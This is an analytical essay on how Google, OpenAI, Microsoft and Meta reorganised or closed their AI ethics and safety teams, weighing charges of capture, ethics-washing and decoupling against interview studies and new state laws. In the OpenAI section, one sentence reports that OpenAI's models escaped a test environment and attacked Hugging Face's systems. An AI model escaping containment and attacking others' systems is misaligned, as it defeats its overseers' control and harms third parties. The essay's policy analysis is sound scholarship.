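In August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive, and Google did not appoint another. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who works at Google's headquarters in California, took over running the lab. A spokesperson said that Hassabis was moving to a larger role in science and long-term strategy, but three DeepMind engineers told Fortune that power was shifting from London to California and that the rest of Google was gradually absorbing the lab (*How stalled models, missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling*, 2026).

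Later that month, Erin Woo of the Wall Street Journal reported that Google would move the AI responsibility team out of DeepMind. According to Drecksler's summary of her report, *Google moves DeepMind's 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026), the team of about 90 people tested models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and studied how chatbots affect their users. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported that Google planned to move the team in early September to global affairs, the division that handles lobbying and public policy.

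Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* reports that members of the team objected to the move. They feared losing access to the developers of Gemini, Google's main family of models, and so losing the knowledge they needed to ask the right research questions. They also expected the move to make their research less independent. Some asked to join research groups that were staying in DeepMind, but Google refused.

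Moving the team from DeepMind to global affairs could reduce its access to information. Researchers who test a model for dangerous abilities need to know how it is changing, and they learn much of this by working beside the people who build it. The move could also make the team either more or less independent. It would no longer answer to the executives whose models it tested, which could make it freer to criticise them. But it would share a boss with the staff who present Google's case to governments. A finding that a model could help somebody make a weapon, or that a chatbot harms some of its users, would be awkward for those colleagues when they argued against new rules.

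Google replied that many of its teams work on safety, and that it was strengthening their ability to inform the safety of its models and products by "bringing our AI responsibility teams closer together". This is partly right, since global affairs already housed trust and safety, where most of RESIN had gone. But Pichai had given nearly the opposite reason in April 2024, when he wanted responsible AI researchers close to the models. Some of the same people may have made both moves. Either arrangement has merits, but Google did not explain why closeness to the models now mattered less.

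### The dispute over OpenAI's Preparedness team

OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether the company's models could cause a catastrophe and designed ways to contain them. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, as part of a "streamlining" before the company sold shares to the public. Weeks earlier, OpenAI's models had escaped from a test environment and attacked the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face.

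OpenAI denied the Financial Times report, which the newspaper did not withdraw. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told Constantin (2026) for *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*. The company said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and self-improving AI, all reporting to its head of safety, Saachi Jain.

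The two accounts differ less than they seem to. The newspaper had also reported that senior staff in existing teams were taking over subjects such as biology and cybersecurity, and nobody appears to have lost a job. The accounts disagree about whether these people still form a team. If they do, OpenAI has only rearranged it; if not, OpenAI has dispersed it, and Jain is the first person in the hierarchy whose job is to consider all of the risks together.

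## Whether the record shows capture

Critics have described the history of these teams as capture, ethics-washing or decoupling. These are different charges, and evidence for one may not support another.

### What each charge would need

Every in-house team depends on its employer, so dependence alone does not prove capture. A critic also has to show that dependence changed the team's work, for instance that researchers softened findings, avoided subjects or kept objections to themselves.

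*Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), a case study of OpenAI, defines ethics-washing as treating ethics as "a reputational asset rather than a binding constraint". The evidence for it would be a team that a company advertised but whose advice never led the company to give anything up.

Decoupling, a gap between policy and practice, can happen unintentionally. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a school principal who introduces a new policy but is rarely in the classroom to see whether teachers follow it. In a subtler form, staff follow the policy but it makes little difference to the results. Researchers can show decoupling by comparing the rules with what people do, without guessing at motives.

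### Whittaker's argument

In *The Steep Cost of Capture* (2021), Meredith Whittaker argued that a few technology companies had gained control over what the world knows about AI. She once led Google's Open Research Group and later became president of the Signal Foundation.

She starts from the premise that the celebrated AI progress of the 2010s came mainly from concentrated data and computing power and owed little to new scientific ideas. Biometric Update's *Big Tech control over AI research*, a summary of the essay, reports that she begins with AlexNet, an image-recognition program that succeeded in 2012. A handful of companies own most of the data and computers, so researchers who want to work on modern AI need those companies' help.

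The next premise is that this dependence shapes what academics study. Whittaker points to company-sponsored PhD programmes, company offices on campuses, and a partnership on "fairness" between Amazon and the US National Science Foundation. She compares this to the Cold War, when the US military influenced university research and punished scientists who dissented.

Her last premise is that critics inside and outside the companies risk retaliation. She adds that companies disarm criticism by paying for it. In a passage quoted by the sociologist Antonio Casilli, she accuses them of "funding and elevating their weakest critics", often AI ethics bodies that take the industry's present form for granted. She concludes that the public and policymakers lose knowledge about AI just when they need it most.

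The essay came out in November 2021, before Meta closed its Responsible Innovation team and Microsoft laid off its ethics and society team. Whittaker had already written about Gebru with Alex Hanna in a WIRED opinion piece at the end of 2020, *Timnit Gebru's Exit From Google Exposes a Crisis in AI*. They called Gebru a dear friend and argued that she had excelled at the job Google hired her to do. They wrote that her exit showed that "corporate-funded research can never be divorced from the realities of power".

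"Never" is too strong, since Microsoft had promoted Gebru's earlier study of faults in its own software. Hanna was still on Gebru's old team when the piece appeared and stayed for another year, so Google did not dismiss every public critic. But the two writers also cited the Reuters report on Google's request for a "positive tone". That report is better evidence of capture than Gebru's dismissal, because it describes managers changing the content of papers.

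*Irresponsible AI* (Hernandez-Garcia, Volokhova and colleagues, 2025) collects figures on how close the field has grown to industry. The share of papers with a big-tech author at two leading machine-learning conferences rose from 13 percent in 2008–09 to 47 percent in 2018–19. The share of new AI PhDs from American and Canadian universities who went into industry rose from 21 percent in 2004 to 70 percent in 2020. These figures support the premise that the field depends on industry, but they are weaker evidence of how that dependence affects research, because a researcher on a company salary may write what they would have written anyway.

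In a blog post named after the essay, Shah (2025) raises two objections to it. The first is that OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral can also build large models, so the boom looks less like a scheme by a few large, established companies. Shah concedes that this leaves researchers as dependent on industry as before. The second is that methods that use more computing power have tended to perform better. Progress since 2021 supports this and gives academics a scientific reason to study what companies build, so their choice of subject is weak evidence of capture.

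### Later writers and "ethics suppression"

*The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (2021) treats the dismissals of Gebru and Mitchell as a sign that companies fit ethics to their business strategy. In *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, Frimpong (2026) compares Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, and adds the restructuring of Google's Responsible Innovation team to the evidence. Frimpong uses "ethics suppression" to mean that formal oversight survives but loses its influence on decisions, usually because competition pushes a company to move quickly. Unlike ethics-washing, it does not require anyone to feign concern for ethics.

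The idea of capture is better than the paper's evidence for it. Frimpong worked alone and used only public documents. He cites a 2019 article for Google's restructuring, but the company split RESIN about five years later. He calls conflict at Microsoft "less visible" and leaves out the ethics and society team, although Platformer had quoted a recording of an executive explaining the cuts.

Still, the term fits what happened at Google fairly well. In 2022 the company held back Imagen, and in 2023, with ChatGPT on the market, it launched Bard over its reviewers' objections. Two products are weak evidence of a trend, and Google did add safeguards to Bard. But anyone who only checked whether the review process still existed could easily miss this kind of decline.

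### Layoffs and duplicated work

Microsoft dismissed the last of its ethics and society team during general layoffs of about 5 percent of its workforce, according to Popular Science's *Microsoft lays off entire AI ethics team*. Companies drop whole functions that they think they can spare rather than cutting evenly, which would have removed at most one of the team's seven members. The general layoffs therefore don't explain why Microsoft chose this team. They also don't explain the team's larger loss five months earlier, which Montgomery blamed on the pressure to ship OpenAI's models.

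The Microsoft team may have been duplicating other people's work. Meyer suggested in Fortune that "arguably redundant roles" are an obvious target for layoffs, and Microsoft said its product teams now had their own people to do this work. Platformer counted three other groups at Microsoft that still worked on AI risk. One employee replied that the closure left a gap in the "holistic design" of AI products, which a specialist on a single product would not fill.

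Both sides had an interest in their answer. Settling the question would require finding out who, after March 2023, was showing designers how to apply the rules and writing memos like the one on Bing Image Creator. Microsoft's headcounts do not show this.

Platformer also mentions that any company might have a less flattering motive, since written warnings can cause legal trouble if they come out in a lawsuit. The Bing memo said that few artists had likely agreed to let their work be used as training data. In February 2023 Getty Images sued another company, Stability AI, over more than 12 million images. There is no evidence that legal risk worried Microsoft's executives when they closed the team.

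### Whether the teams were only for show

A team that exists for show should never stop its company from selling a product. But in 2018 Google's reviews led it to decline to sell general-purpose facial recognition, which Amazon was already selling. Critics can reply that Google chose which refusals to publicise, and that it gave in over Bard, when more money was at stake. This suggests the reviews were real but weak under pressure.

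Some of the advice was also private, and advice cannot improve a company's image if outsiders never hear it. The Bing memo became public through a leak. According to PC Gamer, the Wall Street Journal gave the Meta team's advice against a race filter as an example when it reported that the team had been disbanded.

The closures are hard to reconcile with the charge of ethics-washing, since a decorative team would have cost little to keep and closing it brought bad publicity. They are also hard to reconcile with the charge of capture, since a team that served its employer's interests perfectly would have caused no trouble. More likely, these teams did real work that executives came to value less. A company can still use such a team to look good. Microsoft, for example, praised the ethics and society team's "trailblazing work" in its statement about the closure.

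### Embedded staff and the view from inside

The strongest defence of the closures is that ethics specialists do more good inside product groups. Microsoft told Fortune that it had spent years building responsible AI into its "engineering systems and processes", and Meta and Google gave similar reasons for moving their staff. Critics reply that embedded staff lose their independence, and that nobody is left to turn similar cases into one company-wide rule, as Google did for imitated voices.

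Ali and colleagues offer evidence for and against capture. They interviewed 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on responsible AI at technology companies, and spent about 40 hours at talks, conferences and webinars. Four of the interviewees worked in machine learning without a focus on ethics. Co-author Andrew Smart was at Google Research.

The interviewees said product managers controlled the time and money, and that advice worked best while a product was still an idea. Reviews just before a launch led to a scramble or came too late. This favours embedding. The researchers also contacted ten product managers they knew at big companies. Only one of the six who replied had heard of a responsible AI team at their own company, which also favours embedding.

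But product staff earned promotion by launching things and improving metrics such as revenue and monthly users, and an embedded specialist would have the same targets. At a company that academics had repeatedly criticised for racial bias in its algorithms, one director told the interviewer that he had never needed the fairness team because each product team had its own standards.

The main finding was that ethics workers had little formal authority and relied on personal influence. They cultivated allies and worked out whose opinions mattered to the rest of a product team. One avoided the word "fairness" and told engineers, "I'm here to help you make a better product." A reorganisation can therefore do damage even when everybody keeps a job, because it breaks up the relationships these workers rely on; one intern in the study had three bosses in three months.

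Relying on influence also put the risk on individuals. A man the researchers call Dave had started the AI ethics work at one company, but he left because he expected to end up as a whistleblower and "there were really no protections in place for me". Interviewees thought the risk was greater for people from marginalised groups, and many mentioned Gebru.

*I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (Nahar, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes decoupling at a technology organisation whose governance team had written templates, workflows and training for responsible AI. The researchers observed about 22 hours of meetings and working sessions there in 2023. The data scientists mostly ignored the governance team's materials, and responsible AI came up only once, in passing, in the project meetings that the governance team attended. One developer said she would use the assessment templates only if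 she had to, and another team filled them in afterwards to satisfy clients. Handing responsibility to product teams will achieve little if their members feel this way, but a central team that can only offer templates does not do much better.

### What 161 studies found

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of practitioners from 2019 to August 2025 and found progress. Early studies described a few enthusiasts improvising fairness tests, often after a scandal, while studies since 2023 more often describe regular procedures and specialised jobs. For one of these later studies, a researcher returned in 2023 to 26 people first interviewed in 2020, and they had noticed a broad shift towards taking AI ethics seriously. Meta and Microsoft were closing central teams in those years, so the closures are a poor measure of how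 much responsible AI work the industry does.

Organisational support had improved much less. More than 120 of the papers reported that companies gave responsible AI lower priority than other AI development. Teams were short of staff and had to fit their tests into product groups' schedules. Many practitioners feared that their reviews were turning into box-ticking. A similar number of papers found that people assigned this work lacked training for it. Start-ups had even less capacity for responsible AI work than large companies.

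Deng and colleagues recommend building the work into ordinary product development, which is close to what the companies said they were doing. But the researchers also want dedicated staff, clear responsibility for results, and a way to raise concerns with people who can act on them. Closing a central team can remove all three unless the company moves them elsewhere.

Five of the nine authors, including Deng, work at Microsoft Research. They harshly criticize the industry in their review, which is some evidence that a company's researchers can publish unwelcome findings. But criticizing a whole industry harms an employer less than criticizing one of its products, as Gebru's case suggests.

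### The limits of asking

Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews. Many of those who refused mentioned non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers. The refusals could bias the results in either direction, since employees who were afraid to talk may have had the worst stories and contented ones may not have bothered to reply. The researchers also disguised the companies, so readers cannot match an account to Google, Meta or Microsoft.

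Companies also decide who may observe them. Nahar and colleagues had to rely on notes because the organisation did not permit recording. Of the 161 studies in Deng's review, 106 used interviews, and only three used contextual inquiry, in which researchers question people while watching them work. As a result, researchers know much more about what practitioners say than about what happens when one of them objects to a launch. The agreement among 120 papers is also weaker evidence than it seems, because researchers kept recruiting from similar groups. About 80 percent of the studies included Americans, and only nine included anybody from Asia. Few looked at generative AI, the technology that the companies were hurrying to release when they closed the teams.

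### Mandates, money and law

People who see the problem as decoupling tend to want stronger mandates inside companies. Ali's interviewees wanted leaders to require early reviews and to let ethics staff order changes before a launch. A few interviewees already worked under such a system, in which products found to be sensitive in an impact assessment needed a committee's approval. But executives who grant a mandate can withdraw it when a competitor gets ahead.

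Those who see capture look for funding and protection outside the companies. Hanna and Whittaker proposed a union for tech workers, a tax on the companies to fund independent research, and a right for outside researchers to examine training data. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues suggest that academics refuse the companies' funding. Gebru's institute shows that independent work is possible, and she told the Washington Post that even when she was at Google, she found it easier to influence the company through outside pressure. But RESIN's reviewers could see a product before its launch, which outsiders usually can't.

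Three American states have imposed legal duties on AI developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois will be the first state to require yearly independent audits starting in 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

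These rules address some of the in-house weaknesses. California can fine a developer for breaking its own framework, which makes one kind of decoupling unlawful. But the developer still writes the framework and can revise it, as Google revised its AI Principles. Incident reports and audits will give outsiders information that companies used to keep to themselves. Deng and colleagues warn, however, that evaluators paid by a company are not truly independent, and that firms can satisfy a law with committees and paperwork while changing little else.

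The California law is also narrow. It protects staff who handle the most severe safety risks, and it defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The law might cover someone on DeepMind's responsibility team who tests whether a model could help make a weapon, but it would not have covered Gebru's paper, Meta's race filter or the artists in the Bing memo.

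A company can publish a framework or hire an auditor without keeping a separate ethics team or letting its reviewers stop a launch. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024) points out that rules that rely on internal compliance depend on whether ethics staff can "wield power internally". An annual auditor will rely heavily on what those staff had the time and courage to record.
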